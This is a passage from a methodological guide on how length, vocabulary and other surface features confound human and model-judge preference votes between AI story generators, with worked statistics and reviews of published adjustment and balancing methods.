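The z-score alone doesn't give the size of the difference, but a few assumptions do. If 250 of the stories were longer and 250 shorter, and each pair counts once, the standard error is

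√(0.705 × 0.295 × (1/250 + 1/250)) = 4.1 points

The difference is then about −4 points, with a 95% interval from −12 to +4. If "longer" means longer than the rival story, L is half the difference, with an interval from −6 to +2 points. This would be good evidence against a preference for length as strong as those found elsewhere, but it wouldn't exclude a modest bias in either direction. If the split was uneven, say 450 to 50, the interval for the difference widens to about −20 to +6.

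The three annotators judged the same pairs, so their votes are not independent. Their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa = 0.548). If kappa approximates the correlation between two annotators' votes, three votes on one pair count as about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.548), or 1.4 independent votes, and all 1,500 count as about 716. If Motwani and colleagues had treated the 1,500 votes as independent, the same z-score would mean a difference of only −2.4 points, and the corrected interval would be about −9 to +4.

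The stories may also have been too similar in length for a strong test. In one pair printed in the paper, the prompt asked for 1,000 words and the stories have 1,042 and 1,014. Another source of prompts requires 600 to 800 words. If most pairs were this close, the result shows only that annotators ignored differences of a few percent, and a story 50% longer might have affected them differently.

None of this casts much doubt on the trained model's 70.5% win rate. If its story was longer than its rival in half the pairs, length did not raise that rate, whether or not annotators preferred longer stories. The claim that annotators had no such preference is weaker.

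### Fitting a regression

A split into longer and shorter treats a gap of 10 words like one of 1,000. Logistic regression uses the size of the gap and can handle several features at once:

log-odds that A wins = α + γ × ln(words A / words B) + δ × (MATTR A − MATTR B) + π × position

Position is +1 if the annotator saw A's story first and −1 if they saw B's first, so π measures any tendency to choose the first story. The constant α is the difference in strength between the two systems, θ_A − θ_B. With more than two systems, the evaluator replaces α with the difference between the Bradley-Terry strengths of the two systems in the pair.

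If the coefficient γ is 1, a story's odds of winning rise in proportion to its length. A story twice as long as the other would win an otherwise even comparison 67% of the time, and one 20% longer would win 54.5% of the time. If γ is 0, length makes no difference once the other terms are in the model.

To get the adjusted win rate, the evaluator sets the length and diversity differences to zero, predicts A's chance of winning each pair, and averages the predictions. In the invented example, a regression that records only whether A's story was longer (+1) or shorter (−1) gives α = 0.57 and an adjusted win rate of 64.0%. This is almost the same as the length-balanced rate of 63.75%, and the difference comes from the log-odds scale.

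Using one γ for both systems assumes that extra words help A and B equally. They may help unequally if A adds scenes when it writes more and B adds description. The evaluator can check by replacing the log ratio with two terms, γ_A × ln(words A) − γ_B × ln(words B), and seeing whether the coefficients are similar. This check needs several hundred pairs. With 100 pairs and only 35 losses for A, the basic four-term version is already about as much as the data can support.

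Ordinary regression also treats every row as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow when several people judge the same pair or one person judges many. There are several ways to handle this:

- Taking the majority vote leaves one row per pair. It discards some information but is hard to get wrong.
- A mixed-effects model adds a term for each prompt, since A may suit some prompts better than others, and lets each annotator have their own γ. It needs a fair number of annotators. With three, fitting a separate regression for each is more informative.
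- A bootstrap draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the votes on each one together, refits the regression, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results gives the interval.

Whichever method the evaluator uses, the interval for γ belongs in the paper next to the adjusted win rate.

### Length adjustment in practice

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a simple version of this regression in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and the models learned to write longer summaries. To see how much the extra length had helped, they fitted a logistic regression that used the model that wrote the summary and the log ratio of the two lengths to predict which summary people preferred. They then calculated each model's win rate at equal length.

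Adjusting for length lowered the trained models' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 points, but people still preferred the largest model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length mattered more in the comparison with a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries, where it explained about a third of the gap. The effect of the adjustment can therefore vary widely between comparisons, depending on how much the lengths differ.

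Length-controlled AlpacaEval adds a term for the prompt. AlpacaEval has a language model compare chatbots' answers to 805 instructions with those of one fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues model the result as

log-odds that model m beats baseline b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × d_x

The tanh function flattens large differences in length. A gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two as 0.96 and three as 0.995, so extra length hardly matters once the gap is large. The last term accounts for the difficulty d_x of each instruction, because a model may be strong at recipes and weak at code. Each model has its own φ, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the others' scores.

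Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. One GPT-4 model's raw win rate went from 22.9% when it was concise to 64.3% when it was verbose. Adjustment narrowed the range considerably, to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but a well-chosen length can still raise a model's win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on how long it was told to make its answers.

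The best-known adjustment of human votes is style control on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the site's Bradley-Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. In the first version of the analysis, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

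These three methods measure length differences in different ways. Here is how each would treat an answer 20 tokens longer than its rival:

| Method | Length term | 520 against 500 tokens | 40 against 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | ln(A / B) | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Arena | (A − B) / (A + B) | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Dubois and colleagues | tanh((A − B) / standard deviation) | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |

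Arena's term is very close to half the log ratio unless one text is several times longer than the other, so the first two methods should give nearly the same adjusted results. The third method is less suitable when some prompts ask for 300 words and others for 3,000, because a 200-word gap is obvious in the shorter stories but barely noticeable in the longer ones.

Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for using a Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the unadjusted model became the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena made the change because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A γ estimated from chatbot votes may also be wrong for fiction, so story evaluators should estimate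 their own.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that users in these chats favoured the model on the left and models made by the same company as the one they had been talking to, so it added a term for each bias to the regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also describes a ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

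### The objection that adjustment removes content

Suppose annotators care only about the number of scenes, and each scene takes about 400 words. Longer stories will win more often, so γ will be positive. Setting the length difference to zero will then remove the advantage a system got from writing more scenes, which statisticians call over-adjustment.

Hu and colleagues make this argument about chatbot answers. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability includes traits such as correctness and consistency, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length, and they estimate it with a form of entropy. In their experiments, answers full of broad, unrelated detail won far less than half the time against ordinary ones. On this view, people prefer longer answers mainly because they contain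 more information, so removing the effect of length also removes something people rightly value.

They also asked 25 people who work with language models to compare GPT-4's answers with AlpacaEval's baseline, and found that the length-controlled win rate was much further from people's choices than the raw one:

| GPT-4's instructions | People | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | People, rival answer of similar length |
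|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable, but the first column is the wrong standard for judging this. People in that comparison saw answers of different lengths, so their choices include the length effect that the adjustment is meant to remove. The last column is a fairer standard because people there compared answers of similar length. The length-controlled rate differs from the last column by an average of about 6 points, compared with 16 for the first.

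The objection still partly holds for the last row. The third set of instructions asked for better answers as well as longer ones, and people preferred the results 58.9% of the time even at similar length. The adjusted figure was 49.4%, which suggests that the adjustment removed about 9 points that reflected real quality. The comparison isn't exact, because the rival answers in the last column were new ones written to a set length.

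Including a term for each system in any regression also limits over-adjustment. If A's prose is better than B's in every story, long or short, α includes that advantage and the adjustment does not remove it. Over-adjustment happens only when a system's longer stories are better than its own shorter ones for reasons other than their length. That is quite likely if the system writes more when its idea is richer, and less likely if it writes about 1,000 words whatever the prompt.

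The evaluator can also count the scenes or plot events in each story and add the count to the regression alongside the log length ratio. γ then reflects only the effect of extra words that don't add scenes or events. If γ drops to near zero, annotators were probably responding to events. Counting takes work, and it still misses content that improves a story without adding an event, such as a description of the weather.

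Dubois and colleagues defend their adjustment by pointing out that it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The increase is reasonable evidence that the adjustment corrected the AI judge's excessive preference for long answers, but weaker evidence that it isolated quality, because Arena's voters also prefer longer answers. Someone adjusting human preferences between stories has no comparable outside ranking to check the result against.

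Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who developed Arena's style control, accept part of the objection. They describe their analysis as observational and note that longer answers may also have more substance, as when a chatbot improves its answer by explaining its reasoning step by step. They hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of substance.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that leaderboards report both the raw and the adjusted win rates, which an evaluator can interpret as a range. If A's stories are usually longer, and the extra length is partly padding that annotators like and partly content that deserves credit, A's real advantage lies between the two rates. In the invented example, the range is only 63.75% to 65%, so it hardly matters how much of the extra length deserves credit.

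### When length and system nearly coincide

The regression learns about length from pairs in which the usual order is reversed. If A's story is longer in 95 of 100 pairs, nearly everything depends on the other five. The number of pairs needed to detect an L of 10 points rises steeply as the lengths become more one-sided:

| A's story is longer in | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 194 |
| 70% | about 230 |
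| 90% | about 540 |
| 95% | about 1,020 |
| 99% | about 4,900 |

At 99.3%, the share in Yang and colleagues' legal drafts, the figure would be about 7,000.

A regression on the log length ratio can still produce an adjusted win rate from such data, but only by extrapolation. Hu and colleagues provide a useful example. They had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's instructions at five different lengths and compared the results with its usual answers, which average 364 words:

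| Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The same model wrote both sides of every comparison, so if the instructions changed only length, an ideal adjustment would give about 50% each time. The first four results are fairly close to that. At 913 words, the raw rate falls by 4 points and the adjusted rate by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which could explain the drop in the raw rate. The larger drop in the adjusted rate probably comes from extrapolation, since hardly any answers of that length would have been compared with one as long.

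The length-balanced win rate can mislead when the data are lopsided, because it gives both length groups equal weight, however small one of them is. Suppose A wins 4 of the 5 pairs where its story is longer and 5 of the 95 where it is shorter. Its raw win rate is 9%, but its length-balanced rate is 43%. Dubois and colleagues showed that this weakness can be exploited. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but their length-balanced rate was 40.8 points higher.

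Dubois and colleagues' own regression was also vulnerable, and gave the cut answers 25.9%. Because these answers were both short and terrible, the regression attributed their losses to shortness and predicted that answers of normal length would do well. Dubois and colleagues reduced the figure to 12.2% by adding a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the system before it attributes them to length. The same problem can arise in a story evaluation without any cheating. If a model breaks off early whenever a story goes wrong, its short stories will be its worst ones, and adjusting for length will attribute their losses to shortness instead of quality.

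Before trusting an adjusted win rate, the evaluator should count the pairs on each side and the pairs in which the two lengths are within, say, 10% of each other. If either number is very small, the adjusted rate depends mostly on the statistical model's assumptions.

The evaluator can instead estimate L from pairs of stories by the same system. B writes several stories for each prompt, and annotators see two that differ in length. Neither system has an advantage in such a pair, so the longer-wins rate is 50% + L. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from a single model for a related reason. When answers come from different models, a judge can often pick the better one from its formatting or style.

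Suppose this gives an L of 8 points, and A's story was longer in every pair and won 70% of the time. Length would then account for 8 of the 20 points above an even split, and A's win rate at equal length would be about 62%. The estimate assumes that annotators respond to extra length in A's stories as they do in B's. It can also include an effect of content, because B's longer stories may be the ones with more content.

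## Controlling length before the stories are judged

Before collecting votes, an evaluator can keep the stories in each pair close in length or create pairs in which the usually shorter side is longer, which lopsided data lack. The main methods are to put a word limit in the prompt, cut the finished stories, select pairs of similar length, balance the set so that neither side is usually longer, or rewrite one story to change its length. Each method changes what the votes measure and, if applied carelessly, can replace length with a different confound.

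### A word limit in the prompt

Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark, which uses model judges, asks for stories of 600 to 800 words. Setting such a limit takes no extra work, but it still allows one story to be a third longer than the other. If model A habitually writes 780 words and model B writes 620, A's story is longer in every pair, as it might be without a limit. The limit then helps only if annotators respond to how much longer a story is, and not just to which one is longer. Looser limits help even less. For example, Gurung and Lapata's bounds on chapter length allowed threefold differences.

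A single target works better than a range. Yang and colleagues asked a model for legal drafts with a given word count and accepted the first complete draft within 5% of their target. If a draft missed, they scaled the requested count up or down in proportion to the error and tried again. An evaluator can do the same for both story systems, with a target of 700 words, for example. The evaluator should also report the number of attempts, because needing six tries to hit the target is a fault that users would notice.

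Any limit favours systems that write well at that length. Motwani and colleagues report that ten of the 18 criteria in Mazur's benchmark assess how well a story integrates elements from the prompt. If each criterion covers one element, a 700-word story has about 70 words for each, which rewards compression and leaves no room to build up slowly over several scenes. The Agents' Room versions with several writing agents averaged more than 3,000 words, so an 800-word cap would remove much of what distinguishes them from a plain system.

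Training a model at the length a benchmark requires can add to its advantage on that benchmark. Motwani and colleagues capped their model's stories at 1,024 tokens during training, or roughly 770 words, which is about the length Mazur's benchmark requires. The trained model scored 80.9 on that benchmark, against 77.0 for the untrained model. This is a real improvement at 700 words, but weak evidence that the training improves stories of 3,000 words.

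If the budget allows, the evaluator can request stories at two or three lengths and report a win rate for each. If system A wins at 700 words but loses at 3,000, then which system is better at equal length depends on the length. A regression on the difference in length would not detect this, because the difference is zero in both cases.

### Cutting the stories

*Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* cut every story to 250 words before crowd workers read it. Three workers judged each pair of stories on 110 prompts, and the majority decided the winner. Short texts make a study of that size affordable. EQ-Bench's Creative Writing v3, a benchmark with model judges, cuts texts to 4,000 characters, or about 700 words, before comparing them.

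Cutting stories at 250 words can remove their endings. The 2020 study tested whether better plot planning produces better stories, and its workers judged, among other things, whether each story stayed on topic from start to finish. If the full stories ran well past 250 words, the workers couldn't see whether the plot was resolved or where it wandered later on. The system with the improved plots won its comparisons by statistically significant margins, but those votes cover only the first 250 words.

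Cutting stories to the same number of words also takes readers further through some stories than others. The first 250 words are half of a 500-word story but 8% of a 3,000-word one, so a reader may be comparing a quarrel at its height with a description of the harbour. If one story is only 240 words long, readers see its ending while the other story stops mid-scene, which makes completeness a confound.

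Counting characters instead of words adds a small bias related to vocabulary. At an average of 5.5 characters per word, including the space, 4,000 characters hold about 727 words. At 6 characters, they hold about 667, so the system with the plainer vocabulary gets about 60 more words for its story.

Cutting stories is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know which opening readers prefer. The evaluator should cut at the end of a paragraph, tell annotators that the texts are extracts, and ask which one they would rather continue reading. Stories shorter than the cut need separate treatment. To learn about endings, the evaluator can also have a smaller group of annotators read and judge some pairs in full, then check whether the same system wins.

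### Selecting pairs of similar length

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of English and Chinese creative texts in 51 categories, for testing whether automatic judges share people's taste. The selection process first screened texts for objective correctness, then kept only pairs without confounding factors such as a significant difference in length. Anyone copying this design has to define "significant", for example as a difference of more than 10%.

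Selecting pairs doesn't force every story to the same length. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, reused 526 texts from the benchmark. These averaged 3,509 tokens with a median of 2,179, so some must be much longer than others. Among the language models that judged the pairs without a list of criteria, GPT-5.2 agreed with the human preference 52.7% of the time and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, agreed 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the length cue and removing pairs that differed in correctness may each have made the task harder.

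Keeping only pairs of similar length discards many pairs. Suppose the log ratio of the two lengths follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that a typical pair differs by about a third or less. If the two systems write equally long stories on average, only 25% of pairs fall within 10% of each other, or about 125 out of 500. If system A's stories are typically 30% longer, the share falls to 17%, or about 86 out of 500.

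The remaining pairs may also be unusual. As in any comparison that holds length fixed, they can pair A's richest ideas with B's ordinary ones. This is acceptable in a benchmark for testing judges, which only needs pairs with a reliable human preference, but an evaluator comparing two systems needs pairs that represent what the systems normally write. Generating several stories per prompt and picking the two closest in length keeps every prompt in the study and takes no annotator time, but the chosen stories will still be unusual if the systems' normal lengths are far apart.

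Even after close matching, system A's story could still be the longer one in every remaining pair, say by 5%. Annotators probably wouldn't notice a 5% difference, but the evaluator can remove the doubt by choosing pairs so that each system's story is longer half the time.

### Balancing a set of pairs

A preference dataset can keep pairs of very different lengths if the longer text wins only half the time, as in the Reddit story dataset by Fein and colleagues. Always picking the longer text then does no better than chance, but this balancing can introduce a confound that is much harder to see.

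*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether model judges give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. Part of the benchmark uses human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and people had preferred the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable pairs. To balance the set, the researchers kept every pair in which the shorter answer had won and discarded some of the pairs in which the longer answer had won. In an earlier version, they chose which pairs to discard by the margin of the vote. The two groups were then equal in size, but annotators had been unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other.

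An invented example shows why this matters. Neither of these two judges pays any attention to length, and the close calls are mostly pairs that the longer answer won:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unanimous pairs | 80% | 90% |
| Correct on all other pairs | 70% | 60% |
| Correct when the longer answer won (16% unanimous) | 72% | 65% |
| Correct when the shorter answer won (54% unanimous) | 75% | 76% |

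Judge X is better than Judge Y at choosing between answers of similar quality, and this makes X look biased towards long answers by comparison. X seems to favour short answers by only 4 points, while Y seems to favour them by 11.

Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed the problem by matching the groups on annotator agreement as well. They sorted the pairs that the shorter answer had won by vote margin and number of votes, then filled the other group with the same mix. Each final group has 65 pairs, 49 of them unanimous. Balancing removed 102 of the 232 pairs that had passed their other checks. They also tested the result with a rule that always picks the longer answer, which scored 50.8%. This test is easy to run on any balanced dataset, but the earlier version could have passed it too, so the evaluator should also compare annotator agreement between the groups.

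Someone comparing two story systems should not balance the data by discarding pairs until the longer story wins half the time. If system A's story is longer in all 100 pairs and wins 70 of them, this discards 40 of A's wins and leaves A with a 50% win rate, whatever the quality of its stories.

The safe way to control length is to balance the sample by which system wrote the longer story, before anyone votes. The evaluator generates stories for more prompts than the annotators can read, then randomly draws 50 pairs in which A's story is longer and 50 in which B's is. Under the additive model, length then adds nothing to A's win rate. If A writes the longer story for 90% of prompts, this takes about 500 prompts, since only one in ten gives a pair in which B's story is longer. The prompts where B's story is longer may be unusual, for example because A misunderstood them, so it is worth reading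 a few before paying for votes.

### Reversing the lengths: an experiment with legal drafts

When one system's texts are nearly always longer, the evaluator can create the missing pairs by rewriting. Yang and colleagues did this with their legal drafts for 30 tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). The better draft was longer in 99.3% of the original pairs. The median excellent draft was 1.38 times as long as the good one for the same task and about twice as long as the intermediate one.

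The researchers left the excellent draft alone and had the same model write a new, longer version of the weaker one, using the same settings. If the excellent draft had w_E words and the weaker one w_B, the target for the new version was

T = 2 × w_E − w_B

With drafts of 1,000 and 700 words, the target is 1,300, so the gap is still 300 words but now favours the weaker draft. Twelve of the original lawyers returned to judge the new versions of pairs they had already judged, with the two drafts in random order. They made 300 judgments:

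| Excellent draft against | Judgments | Win rate before | Win rate after | Drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 points (14.6 to 46.9) |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 points (4.3 to 33.8) |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 points (11.3 to 41.1) |

Once the weaker draft was the longer one, the lawyers chose it more often than not. The additive model splits the original result into a part tied to length and a remainder:

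before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3 points (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5). Their average, minus 50, gives Q = 7.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 13.2). The excellent drafts would therefore win 57.0% of the time if they were longer as often as they were shorter. About 66% of their original 20.3-point advantage was tied to length, but that share could be as low as 43% or as high as 94%. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger, because the intervals allow for repeated judgments by the same lawyer but not for several judgments on the same task.

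Yang and colleagues don't call the 13.3 points a bias. Longer drafts may contain more useful analysis, and writing a new version to a set length may have changed its quality in other ways. If the new drafts contained better analysis, and this took c points from the excellent drafts on top of the effect of length, the second equation would become 50 + Q − L − c = 43.7. The calculation above would then overstate L by c/2 and understate Q by the same amount. If c were 6 points, the true values would be L = 10.3 and Q = 10.0, and length would account for about half of the advantage instead of two thirds. If the new drafts were worse because the model padded them, the calculation would instead understate L and overstate Q.

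c may be positive in the comparisons with intermediate drafts. At the median ratio, an intermediate draft had to grow to three times its original length to reach the target, while a good draft had to grow to only 1.8 times. A model with three times the space can cover points it had left out. The estimate of L is indeed larger for intermediate drafts (15.8 points) than for good ones (9.6), but the intervals for the two drops overlap so much that chance could explain the difference.

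In the original comparisons, a wider gap made no clear difference (p = 0.206):

| Gap between the two drafts | Better draft preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

The lawyers may have responded mainly to which draft was longer. If so, using a word limit to halve the gap would have little effect. But the gaps are measured in words, not percentages, so the first row mixes slight differences between long documents with large differences between short ones. We can't tell from it how small a gap has to be before readers stop noticing it.

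An L of 13.3 points is within the suggested starting range for stories, 6 to 15, and unlike the other estimates, it comes from deliberately changing the length. But it comes from legal work and, like the figures for chatbot answers, may be too high for fiction.

### Running a reversal on stories

The legal method needs some changes for fiction. A new draft of a contract analysis still has to analyse the same contract, but a new story written from the same prompt may have a different plot. The evaluator should therefore ask the model to rewrite the existing story instead of writing a new one. Suppose A's stories have about 1,000 words and B's about 700.

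1. List the events in each of B's stories.
2. Have B rewrite each story at its original length. This version shows what rewriting does by itself, such as smoothing out clumsy sentences.
3. Have B rewrite it again at about 1,300 words, adding description and dialogue but no new events.
4. Have B write a third version, also of about 1,300 words, with one or two new scenes.
5. Check all three versions against the list of events, and correct or discard any that lost or changed one.
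6. Show each version against the same story by A, with the order on the screen random.

Using B for every rewrite keeps another model's style out of the comparison. The two long versions separate padding from extra story, much as Hu and colleagues separate the amount of information in an answer from its other merits. Here is how the results might look:

| Version of B's story | A's win rate | Implied L |
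|---|---|---|
| Same length, rewritten | 65% | |
| Longer, same events | 57% | 4 points |
| Longer, new scenes | 45% | 10 points |

Each L is half the drop from the first row. If the evaluator decided in advance to count new scenes as legitimate quality and extra description as padding, length bias accounts for 4 of A's 15 points above an even split. The other 6 points of the second estimate come from having more story. This assumes that B's added scenes are about as good as its usual ones, but a scene forced into a finished plot may be worse.

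Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers judge both versions, which removes the effect of differences between lawyers' standards. With fiction, an annotator who reads the longer version second already knows how the story ends, so it is safer to assign each annotator one version of each story at random. A team that does bring annotators back should include some unchanged pairs, because people may choose differently when they read the same stories again.

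If A's quality advantage is 5 points and L is 10 points, A's win rate should fall from 65% to 45% between the short and long versions. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 190 votes in total, one per pair. If L is 6 points, it takes about 530. A pair-level test needs nearly the same number of votes when each system writes the longer story half the time. When A's stories are longer in 95% of the original pairs, the pair-level test would need over 1,000 votes, but the reversal needs no more than before.

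The additive model assumes that a story gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. To check this, the evaluator can also have A shorten its own stories to about 400 words and compare them with B's originals. The resulting estimate of L should be about the same as the one from lengthening. If it is much larger, shortening probably removed something readers valued, and the estimate from lengthening is the better one to use.

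### Changing the vocabulary alone

Evaluators sometimes try to control for length or showy wording by telling the judge to discount it. The criteria given to the model judge for pairwise comparisons in Creative Writing v3 favour stories that avoid flowery verbosity and vocabulary meant to impress. Motwani and colleagues used a prompt cautioning a similar judge that longer, over-complicated stories are not necessarily better. Such instructions are easy to add, but they correct only for a bias towards long or showy stories. A judge could overcorrect and mark down any long or richly worded story, and evaluators couldn't detect this from the votes alone.

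To measure the effect of wording directly, an evaluator can make two versions of one story, with the same events in the same order and lengths within about 2% of each other. One version repeats ordinary words freely, and the other replaces some of the repetitions with synonyms. Both should be rewrites, so that neither has the advantage of being the original.

Changing a story's unique-word share takes few replacements. In a 1,000-word story with 400 distinct words, replacing 30 repeated words with words that occur nowhere else in the story raises the share from 40% to 43%. The size of the change should match the gap between the systems being compared. In the next-chapter study, 14 replacements per 1,000 words would be enough to match the widest gap among the three similar systems.

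An odd synonym, such as "luminary" for "lamp", can spoil the test, because lay readers may dislike phrases that seem out of place. Researchers can allow only replacements that are about as common as the original word, or add a third version with rare synonyms to measure the effect of oddness separately. The names of characters should stay fixed, because a reader who meets "the keeper", "the old man" and "the guardian" may think they are three people. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should then read every version and mark any word that sounds wrong.

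Annotators can compare the two versions with each other or compare each one with a story by the rival system. The direct comparison needs far fewer votes. If the varied version gains 4 points, about what the French chatbot votes suggest for one standard deviation of variety, detecting the gain takes roughly 1,200 votes in the direct comparison and 4,900 in comparisons with the rival. But annotators who read the same plot twice will notice the wording more than they normally would, so the direct comparison probably exaggerates the effect of wording. It therefore makes sense to run the direct comparison first. If annotators are nearly evenly split when only the wording differs, and there are enough votes to rule out a gain of more than a point or two, wording is unlikely to have decided a comparison between two different stories.

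## When the measures match but preferences differ

When two systems write stories of similar length with equally varied wording and readers still prefer one of them, one possible explanation is that it tells better stories. Gurung and Lapata drew that conclusion about their next-chapter systems. But chance, a surface feature that nobody measured, or a flaw in the procedure could produce the same preference. An evaluator should test for these in that order, because testing for chance takes only the vote counts, looking for other surface features takes the texts, and detecting a procedural flaw may take new votes. Better storytelling should come last and needs separate evidence, because ruling out a few other explanations doesn't establish it.

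### Chance

If readers had no preference between two systems, each vote that isn't a tie would be like a coin toss. An exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one. RL-Trained, which writes from a trained planner's plan, beat Base, which has no plan, by 13 votes to 4:

p = 2 × [C(17,13) + C(17,14) + C(17,15) + C(17,16) + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ = 0.049

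The same calculation, based on the counts behind Gurung and Lapata's published percentages, covers all three systems with similar surface measures:

| Comparison | Votes without ties | Win rate without ties (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Trained against Base | 13–4 | 76% (50–93%) | 0.049 |
| RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning | 11–6 | 65% (38–86%) | 0.33 |
| Base-Reasoning against Base | 12–6 | 67% (41–87%) | 0.24 |

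Only the first result falls below the usual 0.05 threshold, and if one vote had gone the other way, the split would have been 12 to 5 and p would have been 0.14. Its p-value is also the lowest of three, and a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p to be below 0.017. Pooling RL-Trained's votes against both rivals gives 24 to 10 (p = 0.02), but those votes aren't independent because the same 20 RL-Trained chapters appear in both comparisons.

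The 20 chapters also come from only four novels. Gurung and Lapata break down their results by genre, and the genres overlap in a way that makes it possible to work out the result for each novel, if both novels set in the 1970s count as historical:

| Novel | RL-Trained against Base (won–lost–tied) | RL-Trained against Base-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| *The Mercy of Gods* | 5–0–0 | 3–1–1 |
| *The God of the Woods* | 4–0–1 | 2–1–2 |
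| *Where the Dark Stands Still* | 2–2–1 | 3–2–0 |
| *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls* | 2–2–1 | 3–2–0 |

RL-Trained's whole lead over Base comes from two novels, and the systems were level on the other two. Its smaller lead over Base-Reasoning is spread across all four. A new set of novels could easily give a different result, so a follow-up should add novels as well as votes. If RL-Trained's true win rate over Base-Reasoning is 65% excluding ties, detecting it would take about 85 such votes.

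### Features the four measures miss

Here is a three-sentence story: "The lamp went out. The ship struck the rocks. The keeper wept." It has 12 words, 9 of them distinct, so its unique-word share is 75%. Reversing the order of the sentences gives "The keeper wept. The ship struck the rocks. The lamp went out." The word count and unique-word share are the same, but now the lamp fails too late to cause the wreck.

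The other two measures are only slightly better at detecting shuffled sentences. Shuffling changes only the trigrams that run from one sentence into the next, two at each join. In a 1,500-word chapter with 100 sentences, that is about 13% of all trigrams, and most of those would be unseen whether or not the sentences were shuffled. ROUGE-L usually changes if the program treats the story as one sequence of words, but hardly changes if it compares sentence by sentence. Two systems can therefore match on all four measures even if one writes incoherent plots.

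Sentence length can also differ when word counts match. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories, all of 400 to 600 words. The shorter one model's sentences were relative to the other model's, the more often readers preferred its story (r = −0.59). The correlation was nearly as strong (−0.55) among the 40 pairs from OpenAI's models alone, so differences between model families don't fully explain it. The correlation doesn't show that short sentences caused the preference, because the model with shorter sentences may have had other strengths.

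Tone can also affect ratings when stories are similar in length. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026) used 12 stories averaging 408 words, with no significant difference in length between tones. Readers rated the melancholic stories 5.03 on average for emotional resonance and the clinical ones 3.54, but the clinical stories scored highest for following the prompt. The clinical stories were also about two school grades harder to read by a standard readability formula, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

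Clichés may also explain some preferences, though not all readers mind them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts of up to 450 words by AI models and by people with graduate degrees in creative writing. When the models worked from a prompt alone, readers with the same training chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% (both converted from odds ratios). The more confidently an AI detector flagged a text, the less likely the trained readers were to choose it. Stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of that effect, so most of it came from something else.

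*StoryScope* (2026) reports that human stories have more dialogue relative to narration, more locations and more jumps in time than AI stories, which explain their themes more openly. Two models could differ in the same ways. Formatting is easier to check, since a program can count headings, bold text and scene breaks.

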